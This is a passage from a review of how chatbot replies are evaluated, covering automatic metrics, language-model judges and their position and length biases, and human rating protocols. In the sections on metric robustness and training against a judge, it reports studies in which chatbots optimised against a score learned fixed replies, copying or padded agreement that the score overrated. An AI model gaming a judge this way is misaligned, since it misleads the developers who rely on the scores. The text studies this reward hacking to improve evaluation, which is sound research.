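USR gives these scores separately and also combines them into one. To test it, six dialogue researchers rated replies in 60 conversations from each of two collections, Topical-Chat and PersonaChat. USR's Spearman correlation with their ratings of overall quality was 0.42 on Topical-Chat and 0.48 on PersonaChat. The raters' correlations with one another were 0.72 and 0.66.

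The same two researchers built FED, which Yeh and colleagues describe in their comparison. FED uses DialoGPT, a language model trained on Reddit conversations, without further training. It adds a possible next message from the user to the conversation and uses DialoGPT to measure how likely that message is. In an invented example, "Tell me more!" might be likely after an interesting reply, and "You already said that" after a repetitive one. FED scores 18 qualities, each with its own set of follow-up messages.

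### Changes of rank between datasets

By 2021 many new metrics had been tested, but on different data, so it was unclear which was best. Yeh and colleagues compared 23 metrics on ten datasets. Six of the datasets contain reference responses, and 21 metrics have a response-level result on all six. The table ranks some of these 21 by Spearman correlation, with rank 1 the best. GRADE, DEB and USL-H are learned metrics that need no reference, while BERTScore compares the meanings of words in a reply with those in a reference.

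| Metric | Topical-Chat | PersonaChat | ConvAI2 | DailyDialog | Empathetic Dialogues | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR | 1 | 2 | 3 | 13 | 4 | 13 |
| USL-H | 4 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| GRADE | 14 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| DEB | 15 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| METEOR | 2 | 7 | 10 | 17 | 12 | 3 |
| BERTScore | 6 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| ADEM | 19 | 21 | 20 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| FED | 21 | 19 | 21 | 12 | 19 | 21 |

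Small changes in rank mean little, since some of the datasets contain only 240 to 300 replies and many correlations are close together. But GRADE fell from first place to sixteenth as its correlation dropped from 0.57 to 0.12, far too large a drop to be chance. Most metrics did best on the data their developers had used, perhaps because the developers had designed or tuned them for it.

The quality of the chatbots also mattered. METEOR and BERTScore did well on Topical-Chat and Twitter, where the replies came from fairly simple systems. Such systems often produce irrelevant words, which comparison with a reference is enough to catch. The comparison helped less on replies from better systems.

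FED performs very poorly in the table, but it did much better on whole conversations. On one dataset, its correlation with per-dialogue ratings was 0.32, second only to DynaEval's 0.55, while USR's was 0.06. Averaging the scores of all the metrics also worked surprisingly well, beating every individual metric on Topical-Chat and PersonaChat. On DailyDialog, however, the average had a correlation of 0.15, compared with 0.36 for DEB.

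### Searching for replies that metrics overrate

Crude tricks can raise an automatic score. Mehri and Eskenazi found that a fixed string of the ten most common words and punctuation marks in Topical-Chat had an F1 word-overlap score of 25.6, 3.6 points higher than a trained chatbot's.

In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) automated the search for such tricks. They trained the chatbot Blenderbot by reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. The reward was the score a metric gave to each of the chatbot's replies. If the metric measured quality, the chatbot should have improved. The researchers did this with six scores, including USR and two of its parts, on three collections of conversations.

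In every case the chatbot settled on one of three habits:

- It gave one fixed reply to everything. With a metric called MAUDE, it answered every message with "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?"
- It repeated parts of the conversation, sometimes changing "you" to "I".
- It filled a template with words from the conversation, such as "i'm not sure if i'd like to …"

In 15 of the 18 combinations of metric and dataset, these replies scored higher than human replies. The reply about the car had an average MAUDE score of 0.985, compared with 0.898 for human replies. USR's combined score was harder to inflate through training, but copying the conversation raised it to 8.9 on PersonaChat, where human replies scored 7.5. Copying probably works because real replies tend to share topics with the messages before them, so a model that learns to recognise real replies comes to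 rely on shared words.

These tricks also worked on the metrics that did best on the usual test, correlation with human ratings. USR's relevance model, for example, had correlations of 0.52 to 0.61 in Deriu and colleagues' data. But the rated replies came from ordinary chatbots and people. Hardly any of them copied the conversation, and a correlation only shows how a metric behaves on the kinds of reply in the sample.

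### How a language-model judge works

A language-model judge needs no special training. A researcher gives it a prompt that contains instructions, the conversation, and one or two replies. The instructions specify the qualities to look for, such as helpfulness or empathy, and a format for the verdict that a program can read. Many prompts also include a request for the judge to explain its reasons before it decides.

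The judge returns a number for a Likert rating, and "A", "B" or "tie" for a pairwise verdict. After a pairwise verdict, the researcher runs the prompt again with the two replies swapped. In the example of the sister moving abroad, the reply that suggests a framed photograph wins if the judge picks it both times. If the judge picks the first reply both times, the researcher usually records a tie.

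*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) did much to popularise the use of language models as judges. MT-Bench consists of 80 questions with follow-ups, on subjects from creative writing to mathematics. When ties were excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human expert on 85% of pairs of answers, and two experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

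GPT-4's higher figure doesn't show that it judged better than the experts. Suppose that for every pair of answers, 80% of experts prefer the same one. Two experts chosen at random will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A judge that always picks the more popular answer will agree with a random expert 80% of the time, even if the popular answer is wrong. Much of MT-Bench also consists of tasks such as coding and mathematics, so the result is weaker evidence of how well GPT-4 judges conversation.

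### Position, length and self-preference

The order of the answers strongly biased the judges of 2023. When Zheng and colleagues swapped two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude v1 in 24%. Some later models have the same problem. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two long conversations had gone better. Two of the smaller models, Phi-4-Multimodal and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, picked the first one about 90% of the time. Each pair appeared in both orders, so always picking the first would give an accuracy of 50%. Phi-4 scored 50.0%, although its separate ratings of the same conversations identified the better one fairly well.

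Swapping cancels this bias in the average, but it doubles the cost and cannot recover a preference that the judge never formed.

To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred the padded answer in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%. Human raters also tend to prefer longer answers, so some of the length bias in model judges may come from human preferences.

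Length can also mislead a judge that scores replies one at a time. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, used GPT-4o to rate five chatbots. Llama-2 wrote the longest replies, about 170 tokens on average, and the judge gave it 7.5 out of 10 for being specific and engaging. Its replies were also repetitive, and the researchers concluded that length had inflated the rating.

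Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than human raters gave it, and that Claude v1 gave itself one about 25 points higher, but they had too little data to be sure of the cause. Deng and colleagues tested GPT-4o for the same bias by comparing its scores with human scores for each chatbot. The gap was about as large for GPT-4o's own replies as for the others. Gemini 2.5, used as a second judge, ranked the five chatbots in the same order. However, GPT-4o was clearly the best of the five, and a modest bias would be easier to detect between two chatbots of similar quality.

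### The length correction in AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Developers could raise their win rate just by making answers longer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, addressed this with a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each factor contributes to the verdicts. The probability that the judge prefers model m to the baseline b on instruction x is:

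P = σ[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ]

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The first term is the general difference in quality between the two models. In the second term, Δ is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function flattens out, so an answer that is already far longer gains little from more words. The last term accounts for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other.

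After fitting the regression to the judge's verdicts, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all the instructions. This estimates the win rate if both models' answers were equally long. In an invented example, quality contributes 0.2, length 0.8 and the last term zero. The predicted win rate is σ(1.0), or 73%, with the length term and σ(0.2), or 55%, without it.

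Dubois and colleagues tested the length correction by telling one version of GPT-4 to be brief or to be wordy. Depending on the instruction, the model's win rate ranged from 23% to 64% without the correction, but only from 42% to 52% with it. The correction also raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98.

A longer answer may be better because it contains more useful information, and the regression can't fully separate that benefit from padding. The right correction also depends on the kind of conversation. In Züfle and colleagues' recordings of strangers getting to know each other, when one conversation had gone very well and another badly, the longer one was the more successful 83% of the time. In their recordings of people booking flights, the shorter call was better 65% of the time.

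### Judges in recent studies

Zhang and Traum, who re-examined the personalised chatbot LAPDOG, describe the verdicts of people and language models as statistically indistinguishable. Their two human raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.44. Each rater's average correlation with o1 and with DeepSeek-R1 was between 0.29 and 0.54. They base their claim on tests that found no significant difference between these correlations, but with only 20 dialogues, such tests could detect only very large differences. A correlation of 0.44 on 20 replies has a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.74, so the models may be as good as a second human rater or a good deal worse.

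How well a judge performs also depends on which trait it rates. Deng and colleagues had chatbots talk with simulated users who grew steadily more upset and made excuses for bad behaviour. Three trained annotators rated 70 of the conversations, using the same instructions as the judge, GPT-4o. The Spearman correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the annotators' average was 0.65 for empathy, 0.54 for respectful tone, 0.38 for being specific and engaging, and 0.34 for ethical guidance, which means noticing and handling moral risks.

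Deng and colleagues' data don't support their claim that disagreement among people partly explains the low figure for ethical guidance. The annotators' average was about as reliable for ethical guidance (0.69) as for respectful tone (0.68), yet the judge did much better on tone. The gap seems more likely to arise because politeness is visible in a reply's wording, while good moral guidance depends on the whole situation. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about 0.11 to 0.53. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer judges may do better.

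Züfle and colleagues compared language-model judges' scores with participants' own ratings. They used 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, each at least 25 minutes long, after which the participants answered survey questions about how well the conversation had gone. The best judge's scores correlated with the participants' ratings at only 0.32. Judges could tell the most successful conversations from the least successful in up to 94% of pairs, but their accuracy on ordinary pairs was below 70%, compared with 61% for always picking the longer conversation.

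The judges also used the scale differently, so a 7 from one model was not comparable with a 7 from another. The researchers' remedy was to have every new judge score the same 32 conversations, for which the human scores are known, and then to convert its scores:

calibrated score = μₕ + σₕ × (score − μⱼ) / σⱼ

Here μₕ and σₕ are the mean and standard deviation of the human scores on the 32 conversations, and μⱼ and σⱼ are those of the judge's scores. If a judge's scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the human scores average 8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a judge's score of 6 becomes 8.5. The conversion gives all judges a similar range of scores, but it doesn't change how each judge ranks the conversations, so it can't correct a bad ranking.

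In 200 flight-booking calls, customers spoke with a human agent or one of four AI systems, and people compared the calls in pairs. Calibration made the language-model judges' scores for these calls far more alike. But the best judge identified the call that handled the task better in only 65% of pairs, no more often than always picking the shorter call would have. A human rater agreed with the others 84% of the time. All the judges were fairly small open models, with at most 30 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of 2026.

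A larger dataset gives similar correlations. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional writers to compose everyday conversations, such as a chef guiding a beginner through a recipe. Language models wrote alternative next replies, and five people rated how closely each matched the writer's reply in content. Language-model judges' scores correlated with these ratings at 0.23 to 0.40, depending on the prompt, while a simple comparison of sentence embeddings correlated at 0.58.

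This test favours the embeddings, because people rated similarity to a reference, which is what embeddings measure. On another collection, Topical-Chat, the best judge prompt had a correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.40 for the embeddings. The judges also did better when the raters agreed with each other. One judge, scoring from 1 to 5, gave the raters' most common score 63% of the time when all five raters chose it, but 34% of the time when only two did.

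### Training against a judge

Developers increasingly use judges to train models as well as to test them, so models may learn the same tricks that Deriu and colleagues found. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small language model to predict what a person would say next in everyday conversations. A judge compared each prediction with the real human reply and awarded up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the same information.

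The judge's scores rose steadily during training to about 1.4 out of 2, and reached about 1.8 when the model could write out its reasoning before replying. Over the same period, the model became worse at predicting real human replies. The average log-probability it assigned to them fell from −3.56 to −4.4, and to −10.2 for the version that reasoned first.

Two people then compared the models' replies with human ones without knowing which was which. They preferred the original model's reply in 36.5% of cases, but never preferred the reply of the model trained against the judge. That model's replies had become long and full of needless agreement and extra details, and such replies can cover everything in the reference while sounding nothing like a person.

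Training directly on the human replies, without a judge, raised the win rate to 47%. Letting the model reason first, and rewarding reasoning that made the human reply more likely, raised it to almost 50%. Reasoning therefore hurt only when the reward came from the judge, because it helped the model find replies that the judge overrated. The judge had only three billion parameters, and a stronger one would probably be harder to exploit. Gandhi and colleagues also tried several different instructions for the judge, but the models usually learned to exploit those too.

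### Judging stronger chatbots

A judge can pass a test on one set of chatbots and fail on better ones without becoming any less accurate on single replies. Suppose a judge's score equals the true quality of a reply plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.75. The correlation between score and quality is then:

correlation = s / √(s² + 0.75²)

where s is the standard deviation of quality among the replies. If the replies range from awful to excellent and s is 1, the correlation is 0.80. If all the chatbots are good and s is 0.25, the correlation is 0.32. The judge makes errors of the same size in both cases, but among good chatbots the errors are larger than the differences it has to detect. Züfle and colleagues' judges showed this pattern when they separated the best conversations from the worst but struggled with ordinary pairs.

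Stronger chatbots also make different mistakes from weaker ones. A judge may have learned to detect off-topic or ungrammatical replies, which good chatbots rarely produce. A good chatbot may instead make a false statement in a fluent answer or contradict something said thirty messages earlier. Detecting these errors requires factual knowledge or keeping track of the conversation, and the judge may be no better at this than the chatbot.

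USR's results fit this explanation. In the original tests, on a handful of weak systems, its system-level correlation was 1.0. Yeh and colleagues found that it was only 0.13 on conversations from a later competition with much stronger chatbots. These conversations were also longer than those USR was trained on, so the strength of the chatbots was not the only difference.

Combining several scores does not necessarily help. Subasic and colleagues trained several models to predict human ratings from a mixture of metrics and judges. On the conversations they had collected, the most flexible model, a random forest, correlated with style ratings at 0.61, better than any single score, but on replies from a public chatbot comparison the correlation was 0.04. A simpler method, a support vector machine, had correlations of 0.49 on the first dataset and 0.54 on the second. The random forest had probably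 learned peculiarities of the first dataset.

A developer who repeatedly keeps the highest-scoring version of a chatbot makes the problem worse. A version can score highly because it is better or because the judge overrates it, and choosing by score favours both. After many rounds, the chatbot is likely to contain faults that the judge misses, even if the developer never trains directly on the judge's scores.

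### Inheriting people's errors

Researchers validate judges by their agreement with people, so a judge that shares people's mistakes looks better than one that avoids them. Suppose raters see 100 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and prefer the incorrect answer in 30 pairs because it sounds more confident. A judge that always copies the raters makes 30 mistakes but has 100% agreement, while a judge that always picks the correct answer has 70% agreement.

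Lowe and colleagues recognised that people often give good ratings to short, generic replies because they suit almost any conversation, and that a model trained on those ratings, such as ADEM, will score them highly too. They adjusted the training data so that ADEM could not use a reply's length to predict its rating, but this did not remove the preference for generic content, and more ratings of the same kind would have taught ADEM that preference more accurately.

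## Experiments comparing human rating protocols

Researchers test automatic metrics against human judgements, but those judgements depend on how researchers collect them. From 2019 to 2023, several teams had people judge the same chatbots under different protocols. They mainly wanted to find the most sensitive protocol, which would need the fewest hours of paid work to detect a difference between two chatbots. The teams got conflicting results, and some of the protocols that look most sensitive may just exaggerate small differences.

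### The ACUTE-Eval procedure

Before 2019, researchers usually asked people to compare two single replies, or to chat with one chatbot and give it a Likert rating. To avoid the weaknesses of both methods, Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, proposed that raters compare two whole conversations instead. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers collect conversations between people and each chatbot, or reuse conversations from earlier studies.
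2. A rater sees one conversation from each chatbot, side by side. The chatbots' messages appear in colour and their partners' messages in grey, because the partners' contributions shouldn't count.
3. The rater answers one question, such as which speaker sounds more human, and briefly explains the choice. There is no option for a tie.
4. The researchers count the votes and apply a binomial test, which gives the probability that raters tossing coins would produce a result at least as uneven. With 100 votes, this probability is 3.5% for a 61–39 split, which is significant at the usual 5% threshold, and 5.7% for a 60–40 split, which is not.

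The first pair each rater sees is a control question that compares a conversation between two people with one involving a poor chatbot. The researchers discard the votes of anyone who prefers the chatbot, and of raters who never give a reason. Each worker judges only a few pairs, because early trials replicated well only when no single worker had much influence. Li and colleagues also checked the method by putting the same chatbot on both sides, and the votes were close to 50–50.

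Reusing conversations makes the method cheaper. A team with a new chatbot can pair its own conversations with those another team published, so it doesn't have to run the older chatbot again, though it still needs to collect new votes.

### The wording of the question

Li and colleagues also tested 13 questions about how engaging, interesting, human or knowledgeable a speaker was. About 20 people answered each question about a single hand-picked pair of conversations, one between two people and one with a weak chatbot that often repeated itself. The researchers measured agreement as the share of raters who gave the more popular answer.

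For interestingness, agreement ranged from 69.6% to 86.7%. The lowest was for "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?" The best wording asked raters to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and to say who was more interesting. Li and colleagues concluded that phrasing matters and used the best wordings in their later experiments.

Twenty answers per question are too few to support this conclusion. The 95% interval for the difference of 17 percentage points runs from about −8 to 42, so the two wordings may work equally well. The pair was also easy to judge. A question that gets high agreement when raters compare a person with a repetitive chatbot may not get it when they compare two good chatbots. As the researchers note, high agreement doesn't prove that raters understood the question as intended.

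The quality that raters are asked to judge can matter far more than how the question is phrased. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 people compared AI answers with answers that users had posted on an online platform, choosing which looked more human-written and which they would rather like or endorse. They judged the AI's unmodified answers less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred them in 60.4%. The two questions therefore produced opposite winners, although the raters answered both on the same screen, so one answer may have influenced the other.

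### Pairwise judgements compared with Likert ratings

Li and colleagues tested whether their method was more sensitive than Likert ratings by counting how many pairs of speakers differed significantly under each. They took the Likert ratings from earlier papers. The speakers were chatbots and, in some pairs, people. The conversations came from PersonaChat, in which speakers play invented characters, and Wizard of Wikipedia, in which they discuss a topic in depth.

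| Collection and question | Pairs with a Likert result | Likert | Pairwise, chats with people | Pairwise, self-chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia, engaging | 10 | 6 | 8 | – |
| PersonaChat, engaging | 9 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| PersonaChat, interesting | 3 | 2 | 3 | – |
| PersonaChat, human | 3 | 2 | 3 | – |

Across the 25 pairs, pairwise judgements of chats with people showed 17 significant differences and Likert ratings showed 15, a small advantage for pairwise judgements. Likert ratings did better on the PersonaChat engagingness question. The earlier papers used their own raters and sample sizes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the protocol.

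In one case the two methods gave very different results. An earlier team had built one chatbot to avoid repetition and another to be interesting. People who chatted with them rated them almost equally interesting on a Likert scale, only 0.04 points apart. Raters who read the conversations side by side found the second chatbot more interesting 71% of the time. The Likert scale may have been too coarse to show a real difference, or the readers may have noticed something that hardly affected the people chatting.

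### A chatbot that failed in self-chat

For engagingness on PersonaChat, self-chats produced a significant difference for all nine pairs. They also ranked six of the seven chatbots in the same order as chats with people did. The exception was a model from Hugging Face that had come first in the automatic ranking of the ConvAI2 competition.

In conversations with people, this model came fourth of the seven chatbots and beat a simple retrieval system in 55% of comparisons. In self-chat it came last and beat the same system in only 26%. Its conversations with itself quickly degenerated and no longer looked natural. A person's messages probably kept the conversation from degenerating, whereas in self-chat each strange reply became the input for the next one.

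Some of the nine significant results probably come from this collapse, since the model lost to most of the others by about four to one. The collapse is a real failure of the model, but a user would never see it. Li and colleagues recommend self-chat for early development and advise interpreting the results carefully.

### Five protocols on the same chatbots

Smith and colleagues made the most direct comparison of protocols, using four chatbots from the Blender family. They compared a standard model, which has 2.7 billion parameters and writes at least 20 tokens per reply, with three others:

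- **Length pair:** the same model without the minimum length.
- **Size pair:** a version with only 90 million parameters.
- **Fine-tuning pair:** a model of the same size that had learned from Reddit but had no final training on conversations written for the purpose.

Some workers chose between two replies at every turn. Others compared two finished conversations, which were either chats between a person and a chatbot or self-chats, in which a chatbot talks to itself. Other workers chatted with one chatbot, marked each of its six replies as good or not, and gave a Likert rating at the end. The researchers asked about preference, humanness and interestingness.

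The per-turn choices took an average of 5.7 hours of work for each pair and question and yielded 231 ratings. Comparing whole conversations took 6.0 hours and yielded 324 ratings. The chats with a single chatbot took 4.4 hours per chatbot and yielded 411 marks for replies but only 68 Likert ratings.

To put all the results on one scale, the researchers turned the single-chatbot scores into win rates. They repeatedly drew random samples of ratings for two chatbots and counted how often one scored higher. The table gives the standard model's win rate on the preference question.

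| Protocol | Length pair | Size pair | Fine-tuning pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Choice between conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Choice between self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Marks for single replies | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Likert rating at the end | 58% | 60% | 71% |

No protocol did best on all three pairs. Choosing at every turn was best for the fine-tuning pair, perhaps because the Reddit model often wrote replies that made little sense in context. People notice such a reply at once when they are chatting, but may skim over it when reading two finished conversations.

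Both kinds of pairwise judgement did much better than single-chatbot scores on the length pair. Likert ratings were highest on the size pair, at 60%, but this result is weak. With about 68 ratings per chatbot, the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way, so Likert ratings may be no more sensitive than a comparison of conversations, at 56%.

The researchers also assumed that the standard model was better, and treated a higher win rate for it as evidence of a better protocol. This assumption is reasonable for the fine-tuning pair. For the size pair, earlier comparisons of self-chats had found no significant difference, so a protocol that scores the two models equally may be right.

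Smith and colleagues also combined two protocols, mixing per-turn choices with comparisons of self-chats at a ratio of one to five. The mixture gave preference win rates of 80%, 54% and 69% on the three pairs, and did not beat the best single protocol on any of them.

### Winner-takes-all scoring

The 93% for per-turn choice on the fine-tuning pair depends on a scoring rule called winner-takes-all, which gives the whole conversation to the model that won most of its turns. If a rater prefers the standard model's reply in four turns out of five, that model gets 100% for the conversation under this rule, but 80% if the researchers average over turns.

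Smith and colleagues left out the first reply, which was usually a greeting, and averaged over the other five. The standard model's win rate was then 82%, and winner-takes-all raised it to 93%. The winner-takes-all rule could produce this increase by itself, because a model with an 82% chance of winning each turn would win at least three of five turns 96% of the time if the turns were independent. It is debatable which per-turn figure is fairest to compare with the 70% from whole conversations, but even the 82% is higher for this pair.

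Winner-takes-all also turns five votes into one, which makes the results less stable. The researchers divided their data into batches of 45 minutes' work and measured how much the win rate varied between batches. On the size pair, the standard deviation was 8 percentage points with simple averaging and 24 with winner-takes-all. To estimate how much work each protocol needed to reach a significant result, they went back to counting turns, because that worked better.

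Leaving out the first reply also affects the results. In the comparison of model sizes, raters preferred the standard model's opening reply only 26% of the time, apparently because the smaller model was more likely to return their "Hi!" When scoring single replies, the researchers dropped the first two to maximise the standard model's advantage. Such choices are hard to justify in most evaluations, which are run because nobody knows which chatbot is better.

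### Late replies and the final rating

The workers who marked single replies also gave a final Likert rating. Smith and colleagues used a regression to predict this rating from the marks for each turn. Marks from later turns generally had more weight, which suggests a recency effect, a tendency to give recent impressions too much importance.

Some of the extra weight may be justified, since repetition and contradiction only become visible later in a conversation. The chats had just six replies from each chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how people would weigh the parts of a much longer chat.

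### Labelling specific behaviours

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) proposed replacing opinions about quality with yes-or-no questions about each reply. In its method, ABC-Eval, raters answer these questions using 16 labels, such as whether the reply contradicts something the chatbot said earlier, ignores the user, or gets a fact wrong. A chatbot's score for each label is the share of its replies that were given it.

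The researchers collected 400 conversations of about 30 messages each between students and four chatbots. Professional annotators then judged them in four ways: by applying the 16 behaviour labels, by rating each reply on a Likert scale, by rating the whole conversation on a Likert scale, and by comparing two conversations. The Likert ratings and comparisons covered eight qualities, including relevance, consistency and overall quality. Annotators who compared conversations could answer "neither" when they saw no difference.

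A second annotator judged 100 of the conversations. Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was higher for most behaviour labels than for most ratings and comparisons. Likert ratings and comparisons had about the same agreement, although people agreed more about which conversation was better overall than about overall Likert scores. Before using the behaviour labels, annotators practised on example conversations with feedback and had to pass a test. This training may explain part of their higher agreement.

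The researchers then counted how many significant differences each method found among the six possible pairs of chatbots. The totals across all qualities or labels are:

| Method | Significant differences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two conversations | 6 of 48 | 13% |
| Likert rating of the conversation | 18 of 48 | 38% |
| Likert rating of each reply | 26 of 48 | 54% |
| Behaviour labels | 53 of 96 | 55% |

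Comparison did very badly, finding only six significant results out of 48, when chance would have produced two or three even if the chatbots had been identical. This seems to contradict the ACUTE-Eval results, but the test gave each pair of chatbots just 32 comparisons. Without ties, one chatbot had to win 23 of them to reach significance. The test also could not benefit from ACUTE-Eval's ability to reuse each conversation in many pairs. Its annotators had to compare much longer conversations on eight qualities, whereas an ACUTE-Eval rater answers one question.

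Finch and colleagues also tested how well each method covered what makes a conversation good by using its scores to predict the participating students' overall quality ratings. Together, the behaviour labels predicted these ratings better than the other methods did. Emotional understanding, relevance and consistency mattered most.

The labels that best distinguished the chatbots were not always the best predictors of the students' judgements of overall quality. Rates of factual errors differed significantly between the chatbots in all six pairs, but measures of knowledge predicted overall quality poorly. Common-sense errors were among the strongest predictors but distinguished the chatbots in only two pairs, though the four chatbots may have made such errors about equally often. A developer who chose labels only by how well they distinguished chatbots would keep the one for factual errors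 and might drop the one for common sense.

Applying the final set of behaviour labels took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation, compared with 19.9 for Likert ratings of every reply, 4.4 for comparisons and 2.8 for Likert ratings of the whole conversation. Finch and colleagues concluded that a Likert rating of the whole conversation may be the most efficient way to measure overall quality, and recommended adding behaviour labels to find a chatbot's particular weaknesses.

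### Several chatbots in one conversation

Comparing many chatbots in pairs takes many comparisons, so two teams put several chatbots into one conversation. In *FFAEVAL*, Ma, Yao and colleagues (2023) had five chatbots answer every message. The user picked the best reply, and each chatbot then continued as if it had written that reply itself. Each pick earned the chosen chatbot a point, and the team used TrueSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games, to rank the chatbots from the results of many conversations.

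The shared history prevents what Ma and colleagues call cascading bias. Suppose one chatbot says its favourite singer is Michael Jackson and another says it has no favourite. If the user then asks "Why do you love Michael Jackson?", the question suits only the first chatbot. When Ma and colleagues gave each chatbot a separate history, the chatbot chosen first was significantly more likely to win later turns.

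Annotating 2,000 replies from English-language chatbots took about 250 minutes with this method, 530 with ordinary ratings, and 665 with side-by-side conversations in the style of Chatbot Arena. The method's scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the ordinary ratings, compared with 0.55 for the side-by-side conversations.

These correlations are very uncertain because they are based on only five chatbots. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.55 runs from about −0.65 to 0.96. The test also treats ordinary ratings as correct, although doubts about them are a main reason for developing other protocols.

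In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, Liu, Lange and colleagues (2023) tested chatbots in groups of two and four. All four were versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In one design, workers had to pick the best reply at each turn. In the other, they ticked every appropriate reply. If they ticked none, the conversation continued with a random reply or one the worker wrote.

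Workers were more selective with four chatbots on screen, and the gaps between the chatbots shrank. Workers also tended to favour the reply shown first. In the two-chatbot tests, they chose it 55% of the time and the other reply 49% (the total exceeds 100% because some workers ticked both). Showing the replies in random order stops this preference from favouring one chatbot, but the preference still adds noise.

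Workers who saw only one reply at a time produced a different ranking. They approved 94% of the smallest model's replies and 83% to 87% of the others', although the smallest model had clearly lost to its larger version in direct comparison. The researchers suspected that some workers had approved everything without reading carefully. In the other designs, they had filtered out workers who always clicked the same option, but they couldn't do so here because a careful worker might also approve every reply from a good chatbot. The test covered only about a dozen conversations per model.

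Writing a replacement reply gave workers a different reason to be careless. Some seemed to tick poor replies to avoid the extra work.

### Larger differences under forced choice

Forcing workers to choose between two replies may exaggerate the differences between chatbots. Liu, Lange and colleagues compared one of their models with three others under both designs, so their results can be used to check this. The table shows that model's win rate, with half a win given to each model when workers ticked both replies or neither.

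| Opponent | Forced to pick one | Tick all, random fallback | Tick all, written fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Topical-Chat | 62% | 55% | 56% |
| Trained on Wizard of Wikipedia | 62% | 53% | 53% |
| Smaller model | 61% | 56% | 56% |

Forced choice increased the favoured model's advantage against all three opponents by five to nine percentage points. The researchers warn that it may exaggerate differences when two replies are equally good or bad. But ties alone can't explain the gap. Against the Wizard of Wikipedia model with the random fallback, workers ticked both replies or neither in 20% of turns, and the favoured model would have had to win almost all of those turns to reach 62% under forced choice. Workers also made different judgements in the two designs. Those who ticked replies decided whether each one was appropriate, while those who picked one decided which was better,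 and one reply can be better even when both are appropriate.

The same problem appears in Smith and colleagues' comparison of two models that differed in reply length. When workers saw one reply at a time, they marked 70% of the longer replies and 71% of the unrestricted ones as good on the preference question. When they saw both replies, they picked the longer one 67% of the time, excluding the first turn. When they compared whole self-chats, they picked the model with longer replies 82% of the time.

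One explanation is that the longer replies were better and that ratings of single replies were too crude to show it. Workers who chose them often gave reasons such as "detailed" and "information". The researchers' own hypothesis is that showing replies side by side makes a difference in length very obvious, which could turn a mild preference for longer replies into a large majority. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because nobody independently measured whether the longer replies were more useful. The preference for length doesn't depend entirely on the side-by-side display, since workers who saw one reply at a time found 44% of the longer replies interesting but only 35% of the others.

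In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence, using language models as judges. They recorded which answer each of four judges preferred in pairs from MT-Bench. A language model then rewrote the losing answer to make it more confident, wordier or more flattering. In pairwise comparison, the judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, their preference changed in only 9%.

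In another test, judges had to consider only whether an answer followed formatting instructions. Both answers in each pair followed them perfectly, but one had a more attractive style. Judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when rating them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairwise comparisons. The irrelevant difference in style therefore almost always led them to pick a winner in pairwise comparisons.

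These results don't prove that separate scores are more accurate, because a judge that gave every answer a 5 would never change its verdict. A low rate of changed verdicts is an advantage only if the scores still rise when an answer improves. People may also behave differently from the judges, which were open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

Length appears to affect people's scores as well as their choices. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length had a stronger association with people's ratings of AI responses than any other feature. After adjusting for prompt, model and response position, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.56 more rating points, compared with 3.69 for relevance to the prompt and 1.58 for coherence. The comparison probably somewhat understates the associations for relevance and coherence, because a program can count words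 exactly but can only estimate the other two.

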